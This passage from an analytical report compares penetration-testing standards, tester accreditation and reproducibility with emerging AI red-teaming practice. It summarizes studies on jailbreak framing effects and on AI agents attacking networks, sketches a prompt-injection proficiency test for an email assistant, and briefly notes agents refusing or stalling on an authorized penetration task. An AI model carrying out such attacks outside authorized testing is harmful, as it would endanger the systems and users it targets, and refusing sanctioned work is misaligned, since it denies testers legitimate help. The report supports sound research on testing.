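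3. *Threat modelling.* A has in mind a stranger with no account. B has in mind a customer who wants to get into other customers' accounts.
4. *Vulnerability analysis.* Both type a single apostrophe into the username box, and the page returns a database error. This suggests that the page inserts whatever a visitor types straight into a database command, so an attacker may be able to rewrite the command. Testers call this flaw SQL injection.
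5. *Exploitation.* A stops there, because the shop is open for business and a real attack might disrupt it. B writes a working attack and logs in as an administrator.
6. *Post-exploitation.* B finds that the administrator's account gives access to every customer's order history. A has no access to explore.
7. *Reporting.* A reports a probable flaw in the login form. B reports that an outsider can read every customer's orders.

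Both companies followed PTES, so they considered the same questions in the same order, and both found the same flaw. But the companies and the shop had to use their own judgment about the scope, the time, the imagined attacker and whether to exploit the flaw, and the two reports would give the shop very different ideas of how dangerous the flaw is. Detailed technical guidelines would probably help most at the fourth stage, where they can specify an exact input, but they can't determine how much risk the shop should accept at the fifth.

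### How testers used the manuals

Knowles and colleagues interviewed 54 people: 32 from companies that provide tests, 15 clients, and 9 from bodies that set requirements for providers and clients (two people counted as both providers and members of such bodies). All but two of the providers worked in the UK. The interviews were finished by mid-2015, so they are better evidence of what became of the manuals in the UK market than of what testers do now.

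The 32 providers had combined several sources into methods of their own rather than following a single manual, and one described the result as "a combination of everybody's". Sixteen mentioned OWASP, 10 mentioned OSSTMM, six PTES and three NIST. Knowles and colleagues suspected that some providers named manuals mainly to show that their methods had some outside influence. The manuals did guide the design of the in-house methods, so they probably made the providers' work more alike. But a client could not assume that two providers would run the same tests just because both were "aligned to OWASP", as one provider put it.

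ASVS was open to public review and far more specific than PTES, but few providers had heard of it, and only two had tested against it, both because a client asked. One provider thought even experienced testers couldn't meet its requirements in the time clients would pay for. Another blamed a lack of demand, and said the industry would be "all over it" if buyers wanted it. The history of NIST's guide supports this second explanation. One provider said the guide had become more prominent in the previous year because PCI DSS had started to cite it, though the same provider called it "old and invalid". A rule that cites a manual can therefore get testers to use it, whether or not the manual is good.

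Like Company A in the example, many providers avoided exploitation, and some did none by default beyond simple checks such as the apostrophe test. One wrote out attack scenarios and judged whether they were feasible "on the balance of probability". Some clients didn't want a flaw exploited but did want to know what would happen next, so they gave the provider access and asked it to continue as if the attack had worked. Some providers saw the move away from exploitation as a sign of a more professional industry, since a few years earlier testers had often launched attack code in bulk without fully knowing what was in it. Others criticized it, and some said short engagements left no time to check attack code before using it.

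All of these services could be called a "penetration test". Clients who invited bids often couldn't tell what each provider was offering, even among companies with the main UK accreditations, and tended to choose on price. AI red teams face a similar choice between counting a model's compliance as a success and checking that the instructions it gives would work. A buyer can't tell from the term "red-team test" which they chose.

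In the interviews, several clients who needed government-mandated tests also said that similar organizations deliberately narrowed the scope of theirs, because the scheme punished them for whatever the testers found. Two providers had heard the same. This is hearsay, and one client said it preferred a broad scope so that it wouldn't have to pay for a second test of its other services. But the incentive is clear, and no description of attack methods can remove it. An AI developer that expects a regulator or a newspaper to punish a high success rate has the same reason to leave its product's riskiest tools out of the test. Two teams could then reproduce the result exactly and still learn little about the product.

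### Why the providers opposed a fixed method

Most providers opposed any standard for the attack itself. They wanted to fit each test to the client, and they argued that techniques change too fast for a formal document to stay current. Some thought a high-level standard would add nothing to what was already public, while a detailed one could force clients to buy work they didn't need. Providers also saw their own testing and reporting methods as the value they sold.

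The last argument is partly self-interested, since a client that can easily compare companies is in a better position to bargain with them. The argument from flexibility is better, because a tester who finds an unexpected server halfway through a test should look at it, and a fixed script would discourage that. Microsoft's red team made the same argument for leaving discovery unstandardized. That argument is much weaker when a client wants to know whether this year's system is harder to break into than last year's.

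Knowles and colleagues instead recommended standards for the start and end of a test. For the start, they wanted agreed definitions of services such as "vulnerability assessment", "penetration test" and "red team exercise", including the minimum each must cover. Among those they asked, 18 providers and five clients were in favor. A future version of PTES was to have levels of testing, and supporters pointed out that a provider who sold a level and didn't deliver it would be in breach of contract.

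They recommended guidelines for the report written at the end of a test. Reports already had much the same outline, with one part for managers and one for technical staff, but they varied widely in quality. One client said a report was often just the output of a scanning tool saved as a PDF. Only nine of the 32 providers said they included a proof of concept, such as a single command that a client could run to see the flaw. Most offered a retest instead, usually for an extra fee. One provider called leaving out this material a "business decision", and another noted that testers typically produce it anyway because they need it for the retest. Providers therefore had a financial reason to withhold the part of the report that would most help someone else reproduce a finding.

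The third recommendation was guidance for auditors on using test results as evidence. For the attack phase, Knowles and colleagues wanted only more research on ethics and new public methods for unusual systems, such as industrial control systems. They thought the lack of reviewed methods for such systems may have made services vary more.

This does not prove that standardizing attacks is ineffective. Knowles and colleagues knew beforehand that testers were hostile to the idea, so they designed the study to concentrate on other parts of a test. They also asked people what they thought of standards, rather than giving two teams the same manual and the same system and comparing what the teams found. Their recommendations therefore show where the industry would accept standards and where clients most wanted them, but not which standards would produce matching results.

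There is also some evidence that a written standard can become inconsistent once several bodies apply it. Cyber Essentials is a UK scheme for basic security whose higher tier includes outside testing. *Analysis and recommendations for standardization in penetration testing and vulnerability assessment* (Knowles, Baron and McGarr, 2015), an earlier report on the same interviews, describes how the three bodies running the scheme had each adapted it to their own business requirements. Some providers doubted that anyone could apply it consistently, because the testing guidelines were ambiguous and left so much to the tester.

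### The procedures now being written for AI

AI red teaming is at an earlier stage, so manuals may be more useful to it. The providers Knowles and colleagues interviewed agreed that manuals matter in new markets, where they educate clients and create a rough common practice.

The most formal effort is the 42119 series from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC. *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2*, published in November 2025, applies an older series of software-testing standards to AI. A team identifies the risks of an AI system, chooses tests that suit them, and records the work using the older series' templates. The tests may examine the data, the model or the whole system. Two organizations that follow Part 2 will share a vocabulary, a sequence of steps and a set of templates. They may still run different tests, because they may rate the risks differently and because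 the older series allows both manual and automated testing, with or without a script.

The series will have a separate part on red teaming, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 7*. According to the project's published scope, it will cover definitions, risks and attack vectors, methods for planning and carrying out a test, and procedures for reporting the findings. The committee registered the project in April 2025. In August 2026 DIN, the German standards institute, still listed it as an approved work item, meaning the committee had accepted the project but not yet published a standard. Part 7 is meant to give "technology-agnostic guidance" for every type of AI system. Guidance that broad will probably work like PTES, with teams considering the same questions but each answering them in its own way.

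Part 8 is narrower, covering only systems that take a text prompt and generate text, but more ambitious, because it will include requirements as well as guidance. IMDA and EnterpriseSG, two Singaporean government agencies that back the proposal, present it in *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026) as a way to make the results of benchmarks and red teaming more reproducible and comparable. According to the abstract of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 8*, the standard will also include methods for analyzing and interpreting results, which the penetration-testing manuals' stages don't obviously include. But the working group had only prepared a draft by June 2026, and DIN still listed Part 8 as an approved work item in July. Part 8 also builds on Part 7, which is unfinished. And a standard for text-to-text systems may not suit tests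 of agents, such as Anthropic's prompt-injection tests, in which the harm comes from what the agent does.

National institutes have started with the part of testing that is easiest to repeat. NIST's draft AI 800-2, open for comment until March 31, 2026, sets out preliminary best practices for automated benchmark evaluations of language models and agents, mainly for technical staff at organizations that evaluate AI. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), the first guidance from the ten-member International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, has a similarly limited scope. It covers evaluations that use repeatable methods and score each item without direct human judgment, often with another language model as the judge, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026).

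Such guidance can help two laboratories run the same list of prompts in the same way. It isn't written for a human team that changes its approach after each refusal, and that kind of attacker broke most of the scenarios in Anthropic's browser test. After the network met in San Diego, the UK AI Security Institute reported a consensus that evaluators should test whole AI systems as well as models, but no agreed best practice for doing so.

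The institutes have reached much the same view on reporting as the clients of penetration testers. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends that evaluators give enough information for others to understand a result, trust it and use it responsibly.

### How much the attackers' instructions matter

None of these documents would ensure that two teams give their attackers the same instructions. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested whether differences in instructions matter. They first reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 that relied on people and 190 automated ones, and found that the instructions varied along thirteen dimensions. Some instructions were a single sentence, and others were more than 500 words long. One exercise asked people to "make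 the AI behave badly", while others named one area of risk and listed its subcategories. Some instructions never defined harm.

The researchers then ran simulations in which only the instructions changed. They took five real sets of instructions that Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute had used with human red-teamers. A language model rewrote each set for three areas of harm (physical, psychological and to people's autonomy) at three levels of detail, producing 45 sets. For physical harm, the general version named only physical harm, the intermediate version named loss of life, and the specific version added instructions for making the poison ricin.

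The same attack model, GLM-4.7-Flash, wrote 100 prompts from each set and refined them with PAIR, an established automated method. The researchers ran 22,500 attacks against five open-weight models, and 20,812 gave usable results. Another model scored every response from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more counted as a success. The overall success rate was about 17%.

| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate |
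|---|---|
| Harm named in general, intermediate or specific terms | 18.3%, 16.1%, 17.3% |
| Short, medium or long | 18.0%, 14.9%, 19.2% |
| With or without examples | 21.7%, 14.4% |
| With or without a definition of harm | 15.1%, 18.7% |

The seven-point gap for the instructions with examples is as large as many differences buyers would use to choose between models. Feffer and colleagues suggest that an attacker can imitate an example, while a formal definition may make the attack model or its target more likely to refuse. They found the same patterns when they repeated the simulations with a leading commercial model as the attacker, and again with it as the target.

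The evidence on examples and definitions is weaker than the number of attacks suggests, though. The researchers compared original instructions that already had examples with ones that didn't, rather than adding examples to some and removing them from others. The overall rate implies that about two instructions had examples and three didn't. As the researchers acknowledge, any other difference between the two groups could have produced the gap. Length has a related problem, since they measured it after the rewriting and did not control it.

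They did control the degree of detail, and its effects on particular models and types of harm were larger than the averages suggest. On GLM-5.2, the largest target, attacks aimed at physical harm succeeded 13.9% of the time with general instructions and 5.3% with specific ones, probably because the model recognized requests about poisons and refused them. For harm to autonomy, more detail also lowered the success rate, but by very different amounts on different models. Moving from general to specific instructions lowered it from 26.6% to 21.4% on Mistral-Small and from 23.8% to 9.7% on the older Mistral-7B-v0.1. The gap between the two models thus grew from about 3 points to about 12, with the same attacker, attack method and judge. For psychological harm, specific instructions worked best, succeeding 22.7% of the time across the five models.

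Part of this effect comes from a change in the attackers' goals, not from the wording itself. An attacker told to seek physical harm in general can choose an easy goal, but one told to get a recipe for ricin can't. Goals also help explain the finding that the area of harm matters nearly as much as the model under attack, since some kinds of harm are naturally easier to elicit than others. The researchers estimate that a target one standard deviation easier to attack than average multiplies the odds of success by 1.31, and an area of harm one standard deviation easier multiplies them by 1.24. From a starting success rate of 17%, that gives about 21% and 20%. The comparison also depends on which models were tested, and three of the five came from one developer.

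Feffer and colleagues conclude that a success rate can't be interpreted without the instructions behind it, and that results from exercises with different instructions aren't comparable. The second claim is too strong as a general rule. The attack on models' internal workings that Wan and colleagues tested beat its rival by at least 58 points, and no wording effect in these simulations comes close. The claim does seem right for differences of a few points. The simulations also don't show how people respond to instructions. Language models are known to react even to meaningless changes in a prompt's format, while a person can ask what an unclear instruction means. The researchers call for studies with human participants.

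Publishing the instructions would let readers see that two tests differed, but not correct for the difference with any simple adjustment. More detail helped attackers in one area of harm and hindered them in two others, and medium-length instructions did worse than both short and long ones. Two teams that want matching results therefore need to use the same text. Even then, a single text might happen to suit one system's weaknesses, as with the two Mistral models. A safer procedure would include several versions of the instructions and require a separate result for each, which takes little extra work when the attacker is a model and much more when the attackers are people.

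### What to put in writing

A procedure helps two teams agree when it settles a choice that they would otherwise make differently. A list of stages settles very few, although it makes a team less likely to forget one. The advice to standardize the start and end of a test is sound for AI as well, with the attackers' instructions added to the start. For a test of whether outsiders can trick an email assistant into leaking a file, the written procedure might specify:

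- what the attackers must achieve: the assistant actually sends a planted file to an outside address, and a promise to send it doesn't count
- what they may attack, including the assistant's filters and its access to the user's calendar, along with anything left out of scope and who asked for the exclusion
- the full instructions to the attackers, in every version used, with any examples
- when the attackers must stop
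- what to keep from each success: the exact message, the system's version and settings, and a log of what the assistant did, so that another team can send the same message again

A procedure for discovering new weaknesses can leave the attack itself to the testers, as nearly all the providers preferred. But if the two teams want comparable success rates, they also need the same attacks, or the same way of generating them. The penetration-testing industry resisted standardizing the attack, so AI testers can borrow little from its manuals for this.

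## Choosing the testers, and what accreditation guarantees

Even with a written procedure, much depends on the testers, especially when they choose how to look for weaknesses. Most clients cannot judge a tester's skill themselves, so they rely on accreditation for companies and certification, usually by exam, for individuals.

CREST, a not-for-profit body founded in 2006, offers both. It accredits a company against general requirements for the whole organization and further requirements for each service the company sells, such as penetration testing or threat-led testing. According to CREST's *Our Accreditation Standards*, the company's staff don't have to hold CREST qualifications. CREST considers their skills, experience and any qualifications they hold, and whether the company has enough competent people. A client who hires an accredited company therefore knows that CREST was satisfied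 with the staff as a whole, but can't assume that a particular tester has passed a CREST exam.

CHECK, the UK government's scheme, links the company and the individual testers more closely. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) runs it, and companies join as members. Under the NCSC's *CHECK Scheme Standard*, each test team consists of qualified individuals, with one leader who is accountable for the test and must be reachable until it ends. The company also names one person responsible for the service overall and another for its technical delivery. The Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*, the guide to its tests of financial firms, also covers both accredited companies and certified individuals.

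### Criteria written into law

The European Union has put its criteria for testers into a regulation. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) applies to threat-led tests of large banks, stock exchanges and other important financial firms. An external red team must have a manager with at least five years' experience in penetration testing and red teaming, and at least two more testers with two years each. The team's members must have taken part in at least five earlier assignments between them. The testers also have to supply:

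- detailed CVs, with copies of certificates that the market recognizes
- at least five references from earlier assignments
- proof of insurance that covers misconduct and negligence

When the test ends, the testers must also securely delete the passwords they obtained, remove any backdoors and malware they installed, and tell the firm which accounts they compromised. They may not destroy equipment, attack systems outside the agreed scope, or disclose the results without authorization.

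The firm being tested checks the testers against these criteria and shows the evidence to the authority in charge before signing a contract. If the authority thinks the testers fall short, the firm can't hire them. In unusual circumstances, such as when the firm can show that no fully qualified provider is available, it may hire testers who miss one or more of the criteria on experience, references, certificates and insurance, as long as it takes steps to reduce the resulting risks and records them. The rules on cleaning up and conduct still apply.

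A firm may also use its own staff, with the authority's approval, if they have worked there or at a related technology provider for at least 12 months. But it must use external testers for at least every third test, and adding outsiders to an internal team doesn't meet this requirement, because a mixed team counts as internal.

If lawmakers copied these criteria for AI red teaming, most testers might have to qualify through the exception, because few people have spent five years attacking large language models. Few organizations were using such models five years ago, so a requirement for long experience suits this work less well than it suits an established occupation.

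These schemes all reduce some risks. The EU criteria keep out beginners and uninsured companies, and they require testers to dispose of the sensitive data they collect. CHECK gives the client a named person to hold to account, and CREST can discipline members who break its code of conduct. But none of the schemes requires two qualified teams to test the same system and compare findings, so a client can't tell from the credentials whether a second accredited company would have reported the same weaknesses. The interviews by Knowles and colleagues give some reason to doubt it, since clients found that accredited companies offered quite different services under the name "penetration test".

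### When exam material leaks

An exam at least tests a person directly, but only if candidates don't know the questions beforehand. In August 2020, files about two CREST certificates, one for testing infrastructure and one for testing web applications, appeared on GitHub and Dropbox. The files carried the branding of NCC Group, a British security company and CREST member.

CREST appointed an independent investigator, who interviewed 22 people. Muncaster's *CREST Concludes Investigation and Responds to NCC Group Exam Leak Scandal* describes the findings, which CREST released in August 2021 after a year's work. Of about 400 files, 25 contained concerning material, including notes candidates had written from memory after an exam. On two occasions between 2012 and 2014, some NCC Group employees and candidates had breached CREST's code of conduct and their non-disclosure agreements. CREST held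 NCC Group "vicariously responsible" as their employer. It imposed new security and process requirements on the company but did not expel it, because the case fell below the threshold.

In its reply, NCC Group (2021) accepted the requirements and said that it had already improved its processes. It also pointed to the findings that the activities had stopped after 2014 and that there was no evidence the company had known about or condoned them, or that any of its candidates had gained an unfair advantage. According to PortSwigger's *CREST investigation holds NCC Group responsible amid cheating scandal*, nobody established who had posted the files.

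Outsiders have few ways to check these conclusions. The Register's *We'd love to report on the outcome of the CREST exam cheatsheet* (2021) reported that CREST declined to publish the investigator's full report, saying it contained information given in confidence. The panel that examined the report and made recommendations came from CREST's executive, which member companies elect, so NCC Group's industry peers decided what should happen to the company. CREST's president defended the response as proportionate and noted that all members pay the same fee, regardless of size. Brian Honan, a security consultant, told Muncaster that the industry lacked ways to hold individuals, companies or certification bodies accountable.

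Once an exam's content leaks, a pass may reflect memory as well as ability, and the certifier may not learn of the leak for years. In CREST's case, at least six years passed between the breaches and the discovery of the files. CREST considered the leaked material out of date but updated the exams as a precaution. The case doesn't show that CREST-certified testers lacked skill. Leaks would cause the same problem for any test of AI red-teamers, as they do for tests of AI models, which is why Gray Swan keeps its benchmark items private.

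### Ten professionals on one network

Even if every exam were secure, two people who passed might still find different things. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025), a study led from Stanford University, provides a rare measurement of how much testers' findings differ. The researchers paid ten security professionals $2,000 each to attack a large university's computer-science networks, which had about 8,000 machines. All ten received the same written instructions, the same kind of virtual machine and an account with a student's permissions. The researchers asked each to work at least ten hours and told them to proceed as they would for a normal client.

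Together, the ten testers found 49 distinct valid weaknesses. Individually, they had 13, 13, 8, 7, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3 and 3 valid findings, for a total of 69. The average tester had 6.9, or about 14% of the 49, and the top two each had about 27%.

The testers' findings overlapped very little. Eight testers found that they could take over Windows machines through a remote-control device, and six found a server-management console that still had its factory password. Testers found the other 47 weaknesses 55 times in total, so on average 1.2 testers found each one. By these figures, two testers picked at random would have had only about one finding in common.

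Yet all ten found at least one critical weakness that gave them system or administrator access. Every tester would therefore have told the university that an intruder with a student account could take over a machine, even though their lists of things to fix would have been quite different. How far testers agree depends on the question, and agreement on a broad, easily answered question can hide large differences in what they found.

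The 14% can't be read as a general rate of agreement between penetration testers. The scope was very open and the researchers didn't prescribe a method, so some of the differences reflect where people chose to look. The testers had up to ten hours of active work over four days, while most penetration tests last one to two weeks. More time would probably have increased the overlap. Companies also send teams, whose members can find what others miss. One of the two testers with 13 findings had done a lot of research on the network before receiving a machine. The university's IT staff knew about the test and allowed some actions they would normally have blocked.

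The 14% is too high as an estimate of the average tester's share of all the weaknesses on the network, because the pool contains only what these ten people found. An AI agent in the same study exploited an old server that all ten had missed.

Lin and colleagues list the testers' certificates in an appendix. Four testers with the Offensive Security Certified Professional certificate (OSCP), a qualification for penetration testers, had 7, 7, 3 and 3 valid findings. Two with a red-teaming certificate called CRTO had 4 and 6. Both testers with 13 findings listed at least three certificates, but so did one of those with 7. Ten people with so many different certificates are too few to show whether certificates predict performance, but testers with the same certificate differed by more than a factor of two on the same network.

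The appendix also defends certificates as reliable signs of competence, citing surveys in which employers prefer certified staff and pay them more. In one survey, 97% of IT decision-makers said that certified staff add value. These surveys are evidence that employers trust certificates, but they don't show that certified testers find more weaknesses, let alone that different certified testers find the same ones.

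### Automated attackers

Replacing human testers with software might remove the differences between people. Lin and colleagues also tested their own AI agent, ARTEMIS, in which a supervising model assigns tasks to other models and a checking module tries to reproduce each finding before submitting it. They ran two versions that used different models. Each submitted 11 findings, of which nine were valid for the first version and six for the other. On a score that combined severity and technical difficulty, the first version ranked second overall, ahead of nine of the ten people, and the other ranked ahead of five.

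The software around the model mattered as well. OpenAI's GPT-5 outscored five of the people when it ran inside ARTEMIS, two inside OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, and none inside a research agent called CyAgent. Some other agents refused the task or stalled, even though two of them used the same models as ARTEMIS. Two organizations that report "automated testing with GPT-5" may therefore have used very different testers.

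The researchers also chose four weaknesses that people had found and ARTEMIS had missed, and gave the agent hints of varying detail. It found each of the four at least once, but rarely when the hint was little more than which machine to examine. Lin and colleagues conclude that the agent struggled mainly to recognize where a weakness might be, rather than to exploit it. If people have the same difficulty, telling two teams where to look would make their findings more alike than raising the entry requirements for testers would.

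On an open network, nobody knows how many weaknesses it has. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (Erdem, 2026) instead used a small server with three known flaws: a web shop open to SQL injection, a remote login with a weak password, and a file server that let anyone in and held a file of passwords. Four models attacked it 100 times each, with the same instructions and at most 25 turns per run. Full success meant exploiting all three services.

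| Model | Full successes in 100 runs | Different attack paths in 100 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 85 | 48 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61 | 28 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 56 | 98 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 25 | 69 |

An attack path here is the order of a run's attack stages, such as scanning the server, then attacking the web shop, then trying the login. GPT-4o-mini's 56 successful runs took 56 different paths. Qwen's failed runs often ended because the model marked the job finished too early, while GPT-4o-mini's often ran out of turns. Automation did not remove the variation, even with the target and instructions fixed.

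Claude's 61% success rate is misleadingly low, though. Anthropic's servers were overloaded during part of the experiment, and the program that ran the attacks didn't retry after that kind of error. Errors affected 42 of Claude's runs, and only three of those succeeded, while all 58 unaffected runs did. The 61% counts the other 39 runs as failures, although Erdem argues that the outage doesn't bias the rate because it had nothing to do with the model's behavior. Claude was the most reliable of the four attackers when judged by its uninterrupted runs. An earlier draft reported the server errors as refusals by the model, but Erdem withdrew that claim after checking the logs.

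The numbers of attack paths aren't fully comparable either. Claude was mistakenly run with a higher randomness setting than the others, 1.0 instead of 0.3. The models from outside providers received only the last few exchanges of a run, while Qwen, which ran locally, received the whole history. Either difference could affect which path a model took. Someone who read only that the four models had received "the same instructions" would not know about either difference.

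Automation still lets testers measure how much results vary between runs, because software can repeat an attack with no memory of earlier attempts and a person can't. Erdem recommends at least 30 runs for each combination of model and target. With a success rate near 50%, 30 runs give a 95% margin of error of about ±18 percentage points, and 100 runs give about ±10. Readers can't estimate this variation if an organization publishes only a single automated run.

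The models in this study were small or dated by late 2026, and newer ones would probably succeed more often on such a simple target. That doesn't guarantee that their results would agree on a large network, where there is much more to choose from. A second organization may not be able to use the same attacker, because providers change or withdraw their models. For others to reproduce an automated tester's work, an organization needs to state the model's exact version and settings, the software around it, how that software handles errors, and the number of runs.

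### Credentials for testing AI

Human testers already use these tools. *AI raises new questions about what penetration testing proves* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports CREST research in which 81% of the companies that provide threat-led tests used AI beyond experimentation, though with limited autonomy. In July 2026, Simpson (2026) announced CREST's first accreditation for AI-enabled services and wrote that 69% of penetration-testing providers used AI and that 85% expected clients to demand more openness about it. Two companies with the same accreditation may therefore differ in how much of the work their software does.

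That first accreditation, AI-Enabled Penetration Testing, is for companies that use AI to test ordinary systems. It covers how they govern and supervise their tools. Ten companies were the first to receive it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CREST Onboards First Cohort for AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation*. The accreditation does not show that a company can test an AI system, although a hurried buyer could easily think it does.

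A second CREST accreditation, Security Testing of AI, does concern that ability. CREST launched it in August 2026, according to *CREST launches AI testing standard for cyber firms* (Tarre, 2026). Applicants must already hold CREST's penetration-testing accreditation or apply for it at the same time. CREST assesses their expertise, methods, tools and quality controls, how they identify risks specific to AI, and the evidence behind their conclusions. In line with Sinha and colleagues' argument, the standard covers the whole system, including the data it retrieves, its memory, the tools it can use and other systems that act on its output.

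*Capture The Bug wins CREST AI security testing accolade* (Salivio, 2026) reports that the first four companies had received this accreditation by November 2026: Capture The Bug, founded in New Zealand; Cyberis Reply and CyberLab, from the UK; and Swarmnetics, from Singapore. The accreditation is a useful first filter for a buyer who wants to know whether outsiders can trick an AI agent into leaking files. It is probably a weaker guide to a company's ability to judge whether a chatbot handles a distressed user well, which requires different expertise. Like the older schemes, it assesses a company's people and processes rather than comparing what several companies find on one system.

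Individuals can also take exams. *Best AI Security Certifications (2026), Compared by Role* (Korinchak, 2026) lists CompTIA's SecAI+, launched in February 2026, ISACA's AAISM, and several exams from GIAC. These exams serve a range of security jobs, so someone with a certificate in "AI security" may never have attacked a model.

Governments have moved more slowly. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) considers ways to support a high-quality market for outside checks on AI. The roadmap is an earlier step than a working scheme like CHECK, where buyers can look for a member company.

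### Scoring testers on known flaws

Medical and chemical laboratories have a more direct way to check whether testers are reliable. In proficiency testing, an organizer sends the same sample to many laboratories, knows or establishes the right answer, and scores each laboratory on how close its result is. UKAS, the UK's national accreditation body, accredits organizations that run these tests and producers of the reference materials the tests need. An inter-laboratory trial uses a similar arrangement to judge the method rather than the laboratory.

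For penetration testers, the sample would be a system with planted flaws. Erdem's server is a small example, and anyone can rebuild it from the published configuration files. Lin and colleagues also plan to build network replicas that others can run. An organizer would count how many flaws each team found and how many of its reports were false alarms. Without the second count, a team could raise its score by reporting everything that looks suspicious.

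The organizer should also publish which flaws each team found. If a system has 20 planted flaws and two teams find 14 each, the teams get the same score but may share as few as eight findings. A client who hired one team and then the other could receive two rather different reports.

A proficiency test for AI red-teamers would need at least two parts, because red-teamers both discover failures and measure how often known ones occur. For discovery, the organizer could set up an email assistant that ignores instructions hidden in ordinary messages but obeys them in calendar invitations, and see which teams find the flaw. For measurement, it could give every team the same hidden instruction and ask how often the assistant obeys. The organizer would have to measure that rate first. If the assistant obeys in 30% of 2,000 trial runs, the reference rate is accurate to about two percentage points.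 A team that makes 200 attempts should then usually report between 24% and 36%. A team that reports 45% has probably sent something different or counted successes differently.

To find out which, the organizer could also hand out a set of recorded responses that experts have labeled. Each team would score them with its usual judge, whether a person or a model, and the organizer would calculate the judge's true and false positive rates. This would have revealed the large differences between judges that Wan and colleagues found, before any of those judges influenced a published success rate.

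All the teams have to test the same system. Providers of hosted models can update them without telling users, so a team that tests in March may get a different model from one that tests in May. An organizer could avoid this by running a model with downloadable weights on its own servers and changing nothing until the last team has finished. But that system would be less like the commercial products that clients want tested, which have their own filters and account monitoring. A developer could instead agree to freeze one version of its product for the exercise.

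The flaws also have to stay secret until every team has finished, and each round needs new ones. The CREST leak shows how candidates can pass on what they remember. Automated testers may also have prior knowledge, since a model may have read about the target during training. The web shop on Erdem's server is OWASP Juice Shop, a practice application whose flaws are public, so some of the models' success may have come from recall.

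Even if planted flaws are kept secret, the organizer has to think of them first. A good score therefore shows that a team can find failures of a known kind, but it is weaker evidence that the team would find one nobody has imagined. This matters much less for measurement, where the failure is already known. Proficiency testing would therefore help most with tests that produce success rates, where a buyer most needs two teams to agree.

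Testing companies may not volunteer, since those that see their methods as their product have little to gain from a public ranking. But an outside requirement can change their behavior, as the payment-card standard did when it cited NIST's guide. CREST, for example, could require each company it accredits for testing AI to take part in a round every year and show clients its score.

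## How financial regulators run threat-led tests, and what the tests have found

A qualified team can still run a poor test if the client excludes its weakest systems or warns its security staff in advance. Financial regulators in the UK and the EU therefore supervise each threat-led test, as well as setting requirements for the testers. The UK scheme, CBEST, has run since 2014 under the Bank of England, its Prudential Regulation Authority, and the Financial Conduct Authority.

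### One test from start to finish

The Bank of England's guide divides a CBEST test into four phases. Suppose the regulators select a large bank.

*Initiation* takes about six weeks. The regulators write to the bank, which forms a control group of a few senior staff who manage the test and are the only employees who know about it. The regulators choose which of the bank's important services the test will cover, such as customer payments. The control group proposes which computer systems supporting those services to include, and the two sides agree whether the testers should try to steal each system's data, alter it or put the system out of action. The bank then hires two accredited providers, one to research the threats and one to carry out the attack.

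This arrangement partly solves the problem of organizations deliberately narrowing the scope of mandatory tests, which Knowles and colleagues heard about in their interviews. A bank can't leave out its payments service if the regulators have chosen it, but it could still propose only the safer systems behind that service. The guide therefore makes the providers responsible for reporting a firm that excludes vulnerable systems, tips off its security staff or presses for a favorable report.

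*Threat intelligence* takes about ten weeks. The first provider studies the bank as an attacker would, looking for exposed servers, leaked documents and staff details. It also profiles the groups likely to attack the bank and writes scenarios for the testers, such as a criminal gang breaking in through a supplier. The bank supplies some information about its systems, because real attackers may have months to prepare and don't have to obey the law. If the provider finds a serious vulnerability, the bank can fix it immediately, and the testers may later simulate the vulnerability so the repair doesn't disadvantage them. The regulators comment on the findings and scenarios at a three-hour workshop, and the provider must incorporate their comments before finalizing its reports.

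*Penetration testing* takes about 14 weeks. The testers try to capture "flags", agreed signs of success such as control of an account that can release payments. They work on live systems unless there is a legal or ethical reason not to, but they may stop once they reach a point from which a real attacker could do damage. They usually update the control group and the regulators every week. If they make slow progress, the bank can help them reach the next stage, with the regulators' agreement, and the testers record the help in their report. After the attack, they assess how well the bank's security staff detected and responded to it. They also say what they think they could have achieved with more time and resources.

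*Closure* takes about four weeks. The bank writes a plan for fixing the weaknesses and revises it with the regulators, who then follow the repairs for six to twelve months or longer. The four phases add up to 34 weeks, but the regulators say a project takes nine to twelve months on average.

The regulators have a say in who sits in the control group, the scope, the scenarios, any help for the testers and the repair plan. The control group approves the detailed attack plan.

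### What the European rules add

The European Central Bank (ECB) published a similar framework, TIBER-EU, in 2018, which national authorities could choose to adopt. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), an EU law that has applied since January 2025, made such tests compulsory for the firms that authorities select. According to the ECB's *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide*, these firms must be tested at least every three years, although the ECB can change the interval for the large banks it supervises. DORA and its detailed regulation set out what a test must achieve, and TIBER-EU explains how to carry it out.

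The European Commission's regulation requires at least 12 weeks of active attack and at least three scenarios. The scenarios must involve different attackers and methods, and one may be based on a possible future threat rather than current intelligence. The authority approves the scope, the threat report and the attack plan. It assigns a test manager to each test, and the regulation strongly encourages authorities not to let that manager supervise the same firm during the test. This may make the firm more open with the manager, although its supervisors still see the results.

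The firm's defenders, known as the blue team, aren't told about the test. If they detect the attack, the control team (the EU's name for the control group) proposes a way to continue without revealing the test. As a last resort, the testers and defenders can work together for part of the attack. In one version, called "catch-and-release", the defenders catch the testers and then let them carry on.

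Testers who get stuck can receive help, which the regulation calls a "leg-up". This may be information, such as a description of the network, or access, such as an ordinary employee's account. The attack plan describes possible leg-ups, and the final report lists the ones the testers received. Without leg-ups, testers could spend all 12 weeks trying to get past a strong outer defense, and the firm might learn nothing about its internal network.

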